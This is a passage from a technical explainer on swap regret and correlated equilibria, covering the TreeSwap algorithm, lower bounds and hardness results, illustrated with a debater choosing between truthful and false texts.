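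The learner could protect itself by repeating the same text every round, because its realised swap regret would then equal its external regret. Blum and Mansour construct an adversary that penalises repetition. In each round, half of the actions earn 1/2, and each of the others earns 0 or 1 on a fair coin flip. But once the learner plays an action, that action earns 0 for the rest of the game.

Suppose the game lasts fewer than $N/2$ rounds. If the learner repeats an action, it earns nothing, while some action it never plays earns 1/2 in every round. If it tries a new action, a coin may have favoured an unplayed action in that round, and replacing the new action with the best one gains at least 1/4 on average. Later rounds can't cancel this gain, because the replaced action earns 0 from then on. The learner's expected realised swap regret is therefore at least 1/8 per round, however it divides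 its play between old and new actions. Reaching a target of 0.1 takes at least $N/2$ rounds, or $5\times10^{4999}$ for the texts above.

For longer games, the adversary blocks an action only after the learner has played it $8T/N$ times. To avoid blocked actions, the learner must spread its play over a number of actions proportional to $N$, with on the order of $T/N$ rounds for each. Over $n$ rounds of coin tosses, some alternative will be ahead by about $\sqrt n$ through luck. Across these actions, the best remap therefore gains a total on the order of $N\sqrt{T/N}=\sqrt{NT}$.

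Ito raises this lower bound to the order of $\sqrt{NT\log N}$ by showing that for most actions the adversary has not blocked the luckiest alternatives. This matches the upper bound from the reduction, up to a constant factor. However, the theorem requires at least $4N\log N$ rounds, and even at that length the adversary is guaranteed to force swap regret of only 1/4096 per round. The theorem settles how the number of rounds must grow for very small targets, but for a target such as 0.1 the simpler argument above is more informative.

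This kind of luck can also give a better policy higher swap regret. Blum and Mansour describe a game in which fair coins decide the payoffs, except that each action in turn has a slight advantage for $T/N$ rounds. Always playing the favoured action earns the most on average, but this policy has swap regret on the order of $\sqrt{NT\log N}$, because by chance some other action will have done better in each stretch. Playing one action throughout earns slightly less and has swap regret of only about $\sqrt{T\log N}$.

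These lower bounds also rely on payoffs that can differ arbitrarily from one action to the next. *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* (2026) considers a learner whose penalty is a convex function of the number it chooses. Its algorithm keeps total swap regret to about $\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds, even though the learner can choose from infinitely many numbers. Convexity lets the learner apply what it finds out about one number to others, but the payoffs of texts have no such simple structure.

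### Why probabilities leave room for improvement

The adversary that blocks every action after one use can do much less to increase distributional swap regret. Suppose a debater gives all $10^{5000}$ texts equal probability in each of 576,000 rounds. It almost certainly never draws the same text twice, and it earns about 0.5 per round. In every round some unblocked text earns 1, so the debater's realised swap regret is about 0.5.

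The debater's distributional swap regret is only about 0.1. Every text has the same probability in every round, so the best substitute for one text is also the best substitute for all the others. Swap regret therefore equals external regret, which is the lead of the luckiest text over 576,000 rounds of coin tosses. Blocking the texts the debater drew makes almost no difference, because together they hold a negligible share of its probability.

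A debater that plays uniformly learns nothing and does badly against other opponents, so uniform play is not a general solution. But the example shows why the proof of the lower bound fails for distributional swap regret, which is computed from the debater's probabilities. The adversary can raise realised swap regret by punishing only the texts that the debater draws, but to raise distributional swap regret it has to affect texts that together hold a substantial share of the probability.

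The distributional measure is also enough for the purposes described earlier. The bound $\epsilon/g$ on dishonest play already uses the probability of dishonest texts. The link to correlated equilibrium still holds if the umpire picks a past round and then draws a fresh text for each debater from that debater's probabilities in that round.

Blum and Mansour knew that their lower bound did not cover learners that run for fewer rounds than there are actions, and asked whether such a learner could reach low swap regret. The question stayed open until 2023, when Peng and Rubinstein and, independently, Dagan and colleagues proved that it can if the accuracy target is not too small. Dagan and colleagues call their algorithm TreeSwap.

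## How can swap regret be made small without counting actions?

Blum and Mansour's reduction trains one learner for every action, so the number of rounds it needs grows with $N$. TreeSwap instead trains one learner for every stretch of time. It relies on the fact that while a debater's probabilities stay the same, no remap can gain more than always using the best single text, as the example of the debater with uniform probabilities illustrated.

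*Efficient Swap Regret Minimization in Combinatorial Bandits* (Kontogiannis, Pollatos and colleagues, 2026) states that while the debater's probabilities $p$ stay fixed, no remap can earn more than the best single text. Let $F(a)$ be the average payoff of text $a$ over those rounds. With a remap $\phi$, the debater would have earned $\sum_a p(a)F(\phi(a))$ per round. This is a weighted average of the texts' payoffs, so it can't exceed the payoff of the best one. In terms of Hartline's intuition, a learner that doesn't change its behaviour reveals no information for a remap to use.

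A debater must change its probabilities to learn, but if it changes them occasionally, a remap can exploit the differences between stretches of play. TreeSwap handles this by running several learners at very different speeds and mixing their play.

### The TreeSwap algorithm

Dagan and colleagues build TreeSwap from any algorithm with low external regret, such as Hedge. They choose two whole numbers, $M$ and $d$, and the game lasts $T=M^d$ rounds. Copies of the algorithm form a tree with $d$ levels, numbered from 0 at the top to $d-1$ at the bottom.

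1. The single learner at level 0 is active for the whole game. At level 1, $M$ learners take turns, each for $T/M$ rounds. In general, level $i$ has $M^i$ learners, and each is active for $M^{d-i}$ consecutive rounds.
2. Each learner splits its active time into $M$ equal blocks and keeps its probabilities fixed within a block. Before the next block, it averages the payoff functions of the block just finished and updates on this average as if it were a single round.
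3. In every round, one learner per level is active. The debater picks one of these $d$ learners at random, with equal chances, and draws a text from that learner's probabilities.

For example, with $M=10$ and $d=3$, the game lasts 1,000 rounds. The top learner updates every 100 rounds, the middle learners every 10 rounds and the bottom learners every round. When a learner's allotted rounds end, TreeSwap replaces it with a new one that starts from scratch.

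Each learner goes through $M$ blocks, regardless of their length, and payoffs between 0 and 1 still lie in that range when averaged over a block. The earlier analysis of Hedge therefore applies to every learner, with $M$ in place of $T$.

### Nine rounds of TreeSwap

Let $M=3$ and $d=2$, which gives one top learner, three bottom learners and nine rounds. The debater again chooses between the truth, a falsehood and a hedge, with the payoffs from the earlier example. Against the opponent's move 1, these texts earn 0.5, 1 and 0 respectively; against move 2, they earn 0, 0.5 and 1; and against move 3, they earn 1, 0 and 0.5. This time the opponent makes each move three times in a row. All the learners run the Hedge algorithm with $\eta=\ln 4$, so a payoff of 1 multiplies a text's weight by 4, a payoff of 0.5 doubles it and a payoff of 0 leaves it unchanged.

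The table gives each active learner's probabilities for the truth, the falsehood and the hedge, in that order.

| Round | Move | Top learner | Bottom learner | What changes before the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1st: 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Top and 1st bottom learner start |
| 2 | 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1st: 2/7, 4/7, 1/7 | 1st bottom learner updates on round 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1st: 4/21, 16/21, 1/21 | 1st bottom learner updates on round 2 |
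| 4 | 2 | 2/7, 4/7, 1/7 | 2nd: 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Top learner updates on the average of rounds 1–3; 2nd bottom learner starts |
| 5 | 2 | 2/7, 4/7, 1/7 | 2nd: 1/7, 2/7, 4/7 | 2nd bottom learner updates on round 4 |
| 6 | 2 | 2/7, 4/7, 1/7 | 2nd: 1/21, 4/21, 16/21 | 2nd bottom learner updates on round 5 |
| 7 | 3 | 1/7, 4/7, 2/7 | 3rd: 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Top learner updates on the average of rounds 4–6; 3rd bottom learner starts |
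| 8 | 3 | 1/7, 4/7, 2/7 | 3rd: 4/7, 1/7, 2/7 | 3rd bottom learner updates on round 7 |
| 9 | 3 | 1/7, 4/7, 2/7 | 3rd: 16/21, 1/21, 4/21 | 3rd bottom learner updates on round 8 |

The debater averages the two learners' probabilities to get its own. In round 3, for instance, it argues the truth with probability 11/42, the falsehood with 23/42 and the hedge with 8/42.

On its own, the top learner would have done badly because it keeps favouring texts that did well in earlier blocks, just as the opponent moves on. The remap that replaces the truth with the falsehood, the falsehood with the hedge and the hedge with the truth would have increased its earnings by 0.19 per round. The bottom learners adapt quickly enough to make up for this. Over the nine rounds, the mixture earns 0.548 per round, more than the 0.5 that any single text would have earned, and no remap would have increased its earnings.

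### Why swap regret is at most $\rho+1/d$

Dagan and colleagues prove that if each learner has external regret of at most $\rho$ over its $M$ blocks, then the mixture has swap regret of at most $\rho+1/d$. Their proof uses two averages for each level.

- $R_i$ is the average payoff per round of the learners at level $i$.
- $S_i$ is the average payoff per round of a player who divides the game into stretches of $M^{d-i}$ rounds and, with hindsight, plays the best single text in each stretch.

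So $S_0$ is the payoff of the best single text for the whole game, and $S_d$ is the payoff from playing the best text for each round. The averages $S_0, S_1,\dots,S_d$ never decrease, because shorter stretches give the player more chances to switch.

Each learner at level $i$ is active for one stretch of $M^{d-i}$ rounds, and its external regret compares it with the best single text for that stretch. Averaged over all the learners at the level, this gives

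$$S_i-R_i\le\rho.$$

A remap can do better than the best single text for the whole stretch, because the learner changes its probabilities from block to block. But the probabilities are fixed within each block of $M^{d-i-1}$ rounds, so there a remap earns no more than the best single text for that block. The best single text for each block earns $S_{i+1}$ on average over all blocks, so a remap gains at most $S_{i+1}-R_i$ on the play of level $i$.

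The debater plays each level with probability $1/d$, so its swap regret is at most the average of these $d$ gains. Each gain $S_{i+1}-R_i$ is the sum of two parts. One is $S_i-R_i$, which is at most $\rho$. The other is $S_{i+1}-S_i$, and over all the levels these differences add up to $S_d-S_0$. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so that total is at most 1, and swap regret is at most

$$\rho+\frac{S_d-S_0}{d}\le\rho+\frac1d.$$

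An opponent could defeat any one slow learner by changing which text is best when that learner updates. This makes $S_{i+1}-S_i$ large at that learner's level. But these differences add up to at most 1, so the opponent can't make them large at every level. With 20 levels, their average is at most 0.05.

In the nine-round example, $R_0$ is 0.405, $R_1$ is 0.690, $S_0$ is 0.5, and $S_1$ and $S_2$ are both 1. The proof bounds swap regret by half of $0.595+0.310$, or about 0.45, although the actual swap regret is zero. The bound is loose because it allows a different replacement for each learner and each block, whereas a real remap must replace each text the same way throughout. This is also why the proof doesn't require counting the texts. The number of texts affects only $\rho$, the learners' external regret.

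If $T$ is not an exact power of $M$, the game ends before the last learner at some levels finishes. For any $T$ between $M^{d-1}$ and $M^d$, the bound becomes $\rho+3/d$.

### How many rounds does this take?

For an accuracy target of $\epsilon$, one can allow $\epsilon/2$ for external regret and $\epsilon/2$ for $1/d$. By the earlier bound for Hedge, this takes $M=2\ln N/\epsilon^2$ blocks per learner and $d=2/\epsilon$ levels. Ignoring rounding, the number of rounds is

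$$T=\left(\frac{2\ln N}{\epsilon^2}\right)^{2/\epsilon}.$$

Dagan and colleagues write this as $(\log N/\epsilon^2)^{O(1/\epsilon)}$, where $O(1/\epsilon)$ means at most a constant times $1/\epsilon$. The count depends on the number of actions $N$ only through its logarithm, but the accuracy target $\epsilon$ is in the exponent. At $\epsilon=0.5$, squaring the number of actions multiplies this count by 16 and Blum and Mansour's count by $2N$.

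The next table compares the two counts at this very loose target.

| Number of actions | Blum and Mansour | TreeSwap |
|---|---|---|
| $10^3$ | 14 thousand | 9.8 million |
| $10^6$ | 28 million | 150 million |
| $10^9$ | 41 billion | 760 million |
| $10^{12}$ | 55 trillion | 2.4 billion |

TreeSwap is worth using only if there are enough actions for the chosen accuracy. For a target of 0.1 and 1,000 actions, it needs about $10^{63}$ rounds, while Blum and Mansour's algorithm needs 345,000. At that accuracy, TreeSwap needs fewer rounds only above about $10^{88}$ actions. Sets of texts are far larger than that, but TreeSwap still needs an enormous number of rounds. Halving the target more than squares this number, and the lower bounds show that some exponential growth of this kind is unavoidable.

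### Peng and Rubinstein's version

Peng and Rubinstein independently found nearly the same algorithm. Their version runs $2/\epsilon$ copies of Hedge, which they call threads, in parallel. For a block size $H$, thread $k$ updates every $H^{k-1}$ rounds and restarts every $H^k$ rounds. The learner mixes the threads equally. Each thread corresponds to one level of the tree, with thread 1 at the bottom.

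They prove their bound by repeatedly doubling the number of threads. One thread over $H$ rounds is ordinary Hedge. With two threads over $H^2$ rounds, the fast thread plays $H$ separate games of $H$ rounds each, and the slow thread treats each game as one round. With four threads, the slower pair likewise treats each full game of the faster pair as one round. At each doubling, the faster half loses at most the difference between the best text in each round and the best text in each game. The slower half loses at most the difference between the best text in each game and the best text overall. When these two bounds are added, the terms for the best text in each game cancel, as the intermediate averages do in the proof for TreeSwap.

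Their explicit count is $(16\ln N/\epsilon^2)^{2/\epsilon}$ rounds. It has 16 where the calculation above has 2 because they use a looser bound for Hedge. They summarise it as $(\log N/\epsilon)^{O(1/\epsilon)}$, which describes the same growth as Dagan and colleagues' expression, although it looks smaller. Squaring $\log N/\epsilon$ gives at least $\log N/\epsilon^2$, and the unspecified constant in the exponent absorbs the square.

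Both proofs give a loss of $(S_d-S_0)/d$, which is a slightly stronger result than $1/d$. The loss vanishes if one text is the best in every round. It is largest when the best text keeps changing and no single text does well overall, as with a debater that argues a new question in every round.

The two papers differ mainly in how general they are. Peng and Rubinstein analyse Hedge, while Dagan and colleagues allow any learner with low external regret. Peng and Rubinstein point out that this generality lets TreeSwap work with infinitely many actions.

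### What the guarantee assumes

Both algorithms bound distributional swap regret, so the earlier bound $\epsilon/g$ on dishonest play applies to them. The opponent may see the debater's probabilities before choosing its move, but not the text the debater is about to draw. Both algorithms also need full feedback, because every learner updates on the payoffs of all the texts.

With $N$ listed actions, Dagan and colleagues' implementation takes time proportional to $N$ per round on average. It keeps a running total of each action's payoffs, and each active learner stores a copy of these totals from its last update. Subtracting the stored totals from the current ones gives the payoffs for the block just finished, without going back over its rounds. Most rounds change only the bottom learner. In the rare rounds when all $d$ levels update together, the work is proportional to $N/\epsilon$. The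 memory needed is also proportional to $N/\epsilon$, in every round.

For a fixed accuracy, this is a large improvement on Blum and Mansour's reduction, which needs more than $N$ rounds and solves a system of $N$ equations in each. But $N$ steps per round is still infeasible if the actions are texts.

The length of the game also matters because it determines how slowly the upper levels learn. If training stops after $M^{d/2}$ rounds instead of $M^d$, half of the levels will not have updated even once. With Hedge, those levels still give every text the same probability, so at least half of the debater's play consists of uniformly random texts. Kontogiannis and colleagues show how to convert such guarantees into ones that hold at any stopping time, but no conversion makes a short game as accurate as a long one.

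### Infinitely many actions

Blum and Mansour's reduction needs a separate learner for each action, so it can't handle infinitely many actions. TreeSwap can, as long as some algorithm can make external regret small. This matters for the games Dagan and colleagues have in mind, in which an action is a complete setting of a neural network's parameters.

When payoffs are always 0 or 1, whether external regret is learnable depends on the Littlestone dimension. This is defined using binary trees in which each branching point is labelled with a possible move by the opponent. An action follows a path down the tree, going right wherever it would earn 1 against the labelled move and left wherever it would earn 0. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest tree in which every path has some action that follows it.

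In one simple game, each player names a whole number and the player with the higher number earns 1. If the numbers run from 1 to 8, a tree can start with the opponent's 4, continue with 2 or 6, and end with 1, 3, 5 or 7. Each of its eight paths fits one number, so the dimension is 3. In general, a tree of depth $L$ needs $2^L$ different actions, so with $N$ actions the dimension is at most $\log_2 N$. If all whole numbers are allowed, such trees exist at every depth and the dimension is infinite.

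This unlimited game has no approximate correlated equilibrium for any $\epsilon$ below 1/2. Only one player can win, so one of them earns at most 1/2 on average, and that player could win almost every time by committing to a large enough number.

The dimension can also be tiny with infinitely many actions. Suppose the player earns 1 only by naming the same number as the opponent. Only one action goes right at the first branching point, which is naming the number written there. A single action can't follow two different paths further down, so the dimension is 1.

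In a game with Littlestone dimension $L$, reaching external regret of $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $L/\epsilon^2$ rounds, and TreeSwap uses this to reach swap regret of $\epsilon$ in $(L/\epsilon^2)^{O(1/\epsilon)}$ rounds. Every game with a finite Littlestone dimension therefore has an $\epsilon$-correlated equilibrium for every $\epsilon$ above zero. Dagan and colleagues note that nobody had previously known whether such equilibria exist. They prove a similar result for payoffs between 0 and 1, using a version of the dimension that requires payoffs to differ by a minimum margin.

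This also lets us use similarities between texts. Suppose a judge decides each debate only by which of $K$ arguments a text makes, not by its wording. All phrasings of one argument then follow the same path through every tree, so $L$ is at most $\log_2 K$, however many phrasings there are. The guarantee still covers every remap of every text. But real judges respond to wording, and this reduction in $L$ shrinks as more details of the wording affect the verdict.

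Forecasting also has infinitely many actions, because a forecast can be any combination of probabilities. *High-Dimensional Calibration from Swap Regret* (Fishelson, Golowich and colleagues, 2025) uses TreeSwap to produce calibrated forecasts when there are $k$ possible outcomes. Each learner in the tree forecasts the average of the outcomes so far in its own stretch of rounds, and the forecaster picks one of these averages at random. Foster and Vohra's earlier method needs a number of rounds exponential in $k$. For a fixed accuracy $\epsilon$, the new method needs a number only polynomial in $k$, although the power is roughly $1/\epsilon^2$.

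### Correlated equilibria of very large games

If every player in a game runs TreeSwap, the record of their play is an approximate correlated equilibrium. Both 2023 papers use this to compute equilibria in games too large for earlier methods.

The main example is extensive-form games, in which players move in sequence and may have hidden information, as in poker. A strategy is a plan that names a choice for every decision point. A player with 100 decision points and three options at each has $3^{100}$ plans, or about $5\times10^{47}$, but the natural logarithm of this number is only about 110. In a normal-form correlated equilibrium, the umpire gives each player a whole plan before play begins. Researchers had widely suspected that computing such an equilibrium was intractable, which is partly why they studied other kinds, in which the umpire reveals recommendations one decision at a time.

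TreeSwap needs a manageable number of rounds here because that number depends on the logarithm of the number of plans. Each round can also be computed efficiently. Peng and Rubinstein show how to draw a plan with exactly the probabilities Hedge would give it by working through the game tree, without listing the plans. Dagan and colleagues instead use an existing external-regret algorithm for such games. Either way, the running time for any fixed $\epsilon$ is polynomial in the size of the game tree, which makes the method a polynomial-time approximation scheme. The exponent grows in proportion to $1/\epsilon$, so the method becomes impractically slow when high accuracy is needed.

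A debate with several turns is also an extensive-form game, but its tree is far too large for this result to help. A debater who speaks, hears a reply and speaks again needs a planned response to every text the opponent might write. With $10^{5000}$ possible texts, there are at least $10^{5000}$ decision points, and even the logarithm of the number of plans exceeds $10^{5000}$. The number of rounds is therefore moderate only if an action is a single text rather than a plan for a whole conversation.

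The same approach reduces the communication players need. Suppose two players each know only their own payoffs and want to find an approximate correlated equilibrium of a game with $N$ actions each. In every round they can send each other a few actions drawn from their current probabilities, and naming an action takes about $\log_2 N$ bits. For fixed $\epsilon$, the total number of bits is a power of $\log N$, while earlier methods needed roughly $N$ bits.

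If the players have to look up the payoffs one at a time, they can find an approximate correlated equilibrium with about $N$ look-ups, up to powers of $\log N$. Peng and Rubinstein point out that an approximate Nash equilibrium takes nearly $N^2$, so this was the first proof that approximate correlated equilibria need fewer.

### When the learner sees only its own payoff

Dagan and colleagues adapt their method to bandit feedback with an algorithm called BanditTreeSwap. It uses the same tree but makes every block $N$ times as long, so that even the bottom learners keep their probabilities fixed for $N$ rounds. In each round, the algorithm picks one level at random, draws an action from the active learner at that level, and gives the observed payoff only to that learner.

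By the end of its shortest block, a learner has seen about $N/d$ payoffs. It uses them to estimate the average payoff of every action much as EXP3 does, except that it adds a small constant to each action's probability before dividing the payoff by it. This biases the estimates slightly but keeps those for unlikely actions from becoming extremely large.

BanditTreeSwap reaches swap regret of $\epsilon$ in $N\cdot(\log N/\epsilon)^{O(1/\epsilon)}$ rounds. For fixed $\epsilon$ this is close to $N$, whereas earlier bandit methods need about $N^2$. The guarantee is for realised swap regret, which is measured on the actions the learner actually drew. Dagan and colleagues prove it for an oblivious adversary and say that the argument extends to adaptive ones.

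No bandit method can avoid the factor of $N$ in general, because even low external regret requires it, as the earlier argument about one good action hidden among $N$ showed. So BanditTreeSwap still needs more than $10^{5000}$ rounds when the judge scores only the text the debater wrote.

The exception is when one action's payoff gives information about the payoffs of others. Kontogiannis and colleagues study combinatorial bandits, in which an action is a selection from a list of elements and its payoff is the sum of the selected elements' payoffs. For example, a route through a city is a selection of streets, and its travel time is the sum of the times for those streets. Driving one route therefore gives information about every other route that shares a street with it.

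Their algorithm also mixes learners that update at different speeds. It estimates the payoff of every element from the single total it observes, and passes the estimates to all the learners, not only the one whose action it played. For a fixed accuracy, the number of rounds grows only as a power of $\log N$, and in many cases, including routes, the computation per round does too. The guarantee covers only oblivious adversaries and the weaker form of swap regret in which the remap can't depend on the random draws.

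The payoff of a text doesn't have this additive form. A sentence that helps win one debate may hurt in another if the surrounding text contradicts it, so a judge's verdict on a whole text can't be split into fixed scores for its sentences.

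## Is the cost in accuracy unavoidable?

The number of rounds TreeSwap needs grows exponentially in $1/\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the accuracy target. The bound $\epsilon/g$ on dishonest play is useful only if $\epsilon$ is well below $g$, so a method that reached small targets in few rounds would be valuable. Dagan et al. and Peng and Rubinstein prove that no method can do this against every opponent.

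Blum and Mansour's opponent punishes the texts that the learner draws, which barely affects distributional swap regret. The new opponents instead draw the whole sequence of payoffs at random before the game starts. Every learner has some regret against them, no matter how it spreads its probability over texts.

### An opponent that moves through a tree

Dagan and colleagues place the texts at the nodes of a binary tree. In each round, only texts on one path from the root to a leaf can receive any reward, and the opponent goes through the paths from left to right. The root lies on every path, its left child on the first half of them, and each leaf on only one. Texts further down the tree receive slightly more reward per round, but in fewer rounds.

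In a small version with three levels and four rounds, each leaf has two texts, and a coin flip decides which earns 2/3 and which earns 1/3.

| Round | Root | Left child | Right child | Texts at the current leaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 and 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 and 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 and 1/3 |
| 4 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 and 1/3 |
| Total | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 or 1/3 for each text |

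A learner can end with no regret here by playing the root's text in every round. After two rounds it has regret, because the left child's text would have earned twice as much. But in the last two rounds the root's text keeps earning while the left child's earns nothing, and the regret disappears. The learner ends with 2/3, and no text earns more.

To prevent this, Dagan and colleagues give every node above the leaves a main text and a spare. The main text yields the node's payoff for the first half of the node's time on the path. A coin flip then determines which of the two texts yields it for the rest.

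With probability 1/4, the root's main text stops giving reward after round 2, while the left child's main text gives reward in both of its rounds. In that case, a learner that played the root's main text in rounds 1 and 2 received a reward of 1/3 from it, but would have received 2/3 from the left child's main text. Later play cannot cancel this regret, because neither text gives reward again. A learner that always plays the root's main text now has an expected swap regret of at least 1/48 per round.

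The other choices also leave regret. A learner that plays a leaf text picks the worse of the two half the time. A text off the path earns nothing, so the learner would have done better with one on it.

In the full construction, the tree has $D$ levels below the root, where $D$ is about $\log_2 T$ if there are at least four times as many texts as rounds. The text at depth $i$ earns $i/(2D)$, and at each leaf one text earns 1 and the other 0. Each step down the tree except the last therefore adds only $1/(2D)$ to the payoff, which is why the opponent forces less regret per round in longer games.

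The tree needs so many levels because the gains from switching texts more often add up to at most 1 over all timescales, which is the limit used in the proof for TreeSwap. The opponent spreads this total over every timescale, from a few rounds to the whole game, so that the learner risks regret on each of them.

Peng and Rubinstein also use a tree, but with texts only at the leaves. The opponent visits the leaves in order, and a text earns more as the visits get closer to it in the tree. Once the opponent has passed a text, it earns $-1$ for the rest of the game. After each branch, the opponent may also skip the remaining branches beside it, and their texts then earn $-1$ too.

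Their proof considers when the learner plays each text:

- **Before its leaf's turn.** A text in the current branch would have earned more. If the opponent then skips the branch that the learner was playing from, the learner can't make up the difference.
- **During its leaf's turn.** Two texts earn random payoffs, one slightly better on average, and the turn ends before the learner can reliably tell which.
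- **After its leaf's turn.** The text earns $-1$, and the last text in the tree would have done better.

### How many rounds do the lower bounds require?

Peng and Rubinstein prove that the total swap regret over $T$ rounds is at least on the order of

$$\min\left\{\frac{T}{\log T},\ \sqrt{N^{1-o(1)}\,T}\right\},$$

where $o(1)$ stands for a quantity that goes to zero as $N$ grows. With far more texts than rounds, the first term is the smaller one, and dividing by $T$ gives a regret per round of at least $c/\log T$ for some constant $c$. To bring this below $\epsilon$, the learner needs at least $e^{c/\epsilon}$ rounds. Halving the target squares that number. The second term applies in longer games and gives a minimum of nearly $N/\epsilon^2$ rounds, close to what Blum and Mansour's reduction needs.

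Dagan and colleagues obtain a lower bound of the same kind with a smaller exponent. For an adaptive opponent, they show that the number of rounds must be at least on the order of

$$\min\left\{\frac{\log N}{\epsilon^2}+2^{c\,\epsilon^{-1/3}},\ \frac{N}{\epsilon^2\log^{10}N}\right\}.$$

Low external regret requires the term $\log N/\epsilon^2$, and low swap regret always implies low external regret. The oblivious tree opponent gives $\epsilon^{-1/5}$ instead of $\epsilon^{-1/3}$, or $\epsilon^{-1/6}$ if the payoffs of all texts in a round must add up to at most 1.

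For very large $N$, the best possible count therefore lies between $e^{c/\epsilon}$ and TreeSwap's $(2\ln N/\epsilon^2)^{2/\epsilon}$. Both have $1/\epsilon$ in the exponent, so no improvement to TreeSwap can remove it. The base remains unsettled, and in TreeSwap it grows with $\log N$.

Simple payoffs don't prevent the loss in accuracy either. In the version where payoffs add up to at most 1, the game can be the earlier one with Littlestone dimension 1, in which the learner earns 1 only for naming the same action as the opponent. Achieving low external regret in that game takes few rounds, but achieving low swap regret still takes exponentially many.

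The opponent also doesn't need to distinguish between all $N$ texts. If there are many more texts than rounds, the opponent in Peng and Rubinstein's construction can give large groups of texts the same payoff. So the earlier judge, who responds only to which of $K$ arguments a text makes, would avoid the need for exponentially many rounds only if $K$ were small enough for Blum and Mansour's method to be practical.

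These theorems describe what happens as the target approaches zero, and their constants are very small. One step in the proof by Dagan and colleagues loses a factor of $184D^5$, so the swap regret that the opponent is guaranteed to force in a million rounds is less than two billionths. Peng and Rubinstein's proof has better constants, but it guarantees at most about 1/38,000, even for the smallest tree. A sharper analysis might improve both figures. Neither proof yet shows that reaching a target of 0.1 takes more rounds than reaching low external regret, although the only known methods for reaching that target with so many texts need enormously more rounds.

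### Does the structure of sequential games help?

In an extensive-form game, an action is a plan for every decision a player may face. Plans that make many of the same choices earn similar payoffs, so the opponent can't set the payoff of each plan separately. One might hope that this structure makes low swap regret cheaper. Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, prove that it does not when the target is small. In some games of dimension $d$, meaning that the player's decision tree has $d$ endpoints, any learner needs more than

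$$\exp\left(c\,\min\left\{d^{1/14},\ \epsilon^{-1/6}\right\}\right)$$

rounds to reach swap regret $\epsilon$. The theorem first appeared in Daskalakis, Farina and colleagues (2024), *A Lower Bound on Swap Regret in Extensive-Form Games*. It limits what a learner can find out from the rounds it has played, so it holds even for a learner with unlimited computing power.

The result rules out a round count polynomial in both $d$ and $1/\epsilon$. It is consistent with TreeSwap, whose round count in these games is polynomial in $d$ for a fixed target. The result again concerns very large games, because the exponent is $1/14$ and $d^{1/14}$ reaches 10 only when $d$ is $10^{14}$.

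The proof embeds the earlier tree opponent in a short question-and-answer game. The learner picks one of $k$ topics, the opponent picks one of $n$ questions on it, and the learner answers yes or no. A plan is a topic and a list of $n$ answers, written as a vector of $+1$s and $-1$s. The opponent also has a topic and a list. If the topics match, the plan's payoff is the share of answers on which the lists agree minus the share on which they disagree, and otherwise it is zero.

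Two identical lists give a payoff of 1, while two random lists agree on about half the answers and give a payoff close to zero. Even among ten billion random lists of 10,000 answers each, the paper's bound gives about a 98% chance that every pair agrees on between 45% and 55% of the answers. Each list can therefore stand for one text in the tree, although the game has only $2kn$ endpoints.

The opponent assigns a random list to each text and then follows the old sequence. A list that partly agrees with those of many texts earns the learner only about as much as occasionally playing the last of those texts. The learner can't match lists it hasn't seen yet, except by luck, and matching old lists doesn't help because the opponent takes the texts at each level of the tree in order and never goes back. Anagnostides and colleagues use this to turn any successful learner in the new game into one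 that succeeds against the old opponent. Since no learner can succeed against the old opponent, none can succeed in the new game either.

Anagnostides and colleagues report that Fishelson and coauthors used the same theorem to prove an exponential lower bound for calibrated forecasts with many possible outcomes.

### Can one compute an equilibrium without learning?

The lower bounds so far concern players who learn by playing. A program that knows every player's payoffs could instead compute a correlated equilibrium directly. Linear programming does this exactly, in polynomial time, for games written out as payoff tables. Finding a Nash equilibrium is harder. It is among the hardest problems in PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a solution but have no known efficient general method. A problem is PPAD-hard if an efficient method for it would give an efficient method for every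 problem in the class.

Anagnostides and colleagues show that correlated equilibria lose their advantage in some games with very large strategy sets. Their results limit both the accuracy and the support, meaning the number of combinations of strategies the equilibrium may include.

- In two-player games where each player chooses a point in a $d$-dimensional cube, and each player's payoff is a quadratic function of that player's own point, the problem is PPAD-hard for any support limit $d^C$ if the required accuracy is $d^{-c}$. The constant $c$ depends on $C$.
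- In games with a fixed number of players, where linear inequalities define the strategies and payoffs are linear in each player's own strategy, the problem is PPAD-hard for supports up to any fixed power of the game's description length if the accuracy is exponentially small.
- In the same games, it is already PPAD-hard at an accuracy of one over some power of the description length, assuming the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture. This conjecture states that it is PPAD-hard to satisfy even most of the gates in certain circuits approximately. OpenAI has announced a proof of it, which would remove the assumption.

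The first result uses an imitation game. Let $f$ be a continuous map from the cube to itself. Player 1 chooses a point $x$ to match player 2's point $y$, while player 2 chooses $y$ to match $f(x)$. At a Nash equilibrium without randomisation, $x=y=f(x)$, so $x$ is a fixed point of $f$, and finding fixed points is PPAD-hard. A correlated equilibrium yields only a set of points, each of which is an average of the images of points in the set. A cycle of $f$ has this property even if none of its points is fixed.

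The proof must therefore recover a fixed point from such a set. For cycles, it replaces $f$ with a slower map that moves each point only a small fraction $\alpha$ of the way to its image. A cycle of $k$ points under the slow map can't be wider than about $k\alpha$. If $f$ doesn't change too abruptly, it moves all of these points by nearly the same vector. But the moves around a cycle add up to zero, so each must be close to zero, and every point is nearly fixed by $f$. General sets require several slow maps at once.

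The argument also explains the limit on support, because a wide cycle can exist even under a slow map if it has enough points. Anagnostides and colleagues note that, for any continuous $f$, applying $f$ about $1/\epsilon$ times and listing the points gives a set with the averaging property up to an error of $\epsilon$. Finding such a set is hard only when the error must be small compared with the number of points allowed.

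None of these hardness results covers extensive-form games, whose strategy sets have a more specific structure. Anagnostides and colleagues list the complexity of computing correlated equilibria of these games to high accuracy as an open problem. An efficient method might therefore exist, but the lower bound for learners rules out one in which each player runs an algorithm with low swap regret against every opponent.

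### What if the opponent does not change?

Low swap regret requires no extra loss of accuracy if the payoff functions are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Debate meets this condition if questions come at random from the same pool, the judge stays the same and the opponent doesn't learn.

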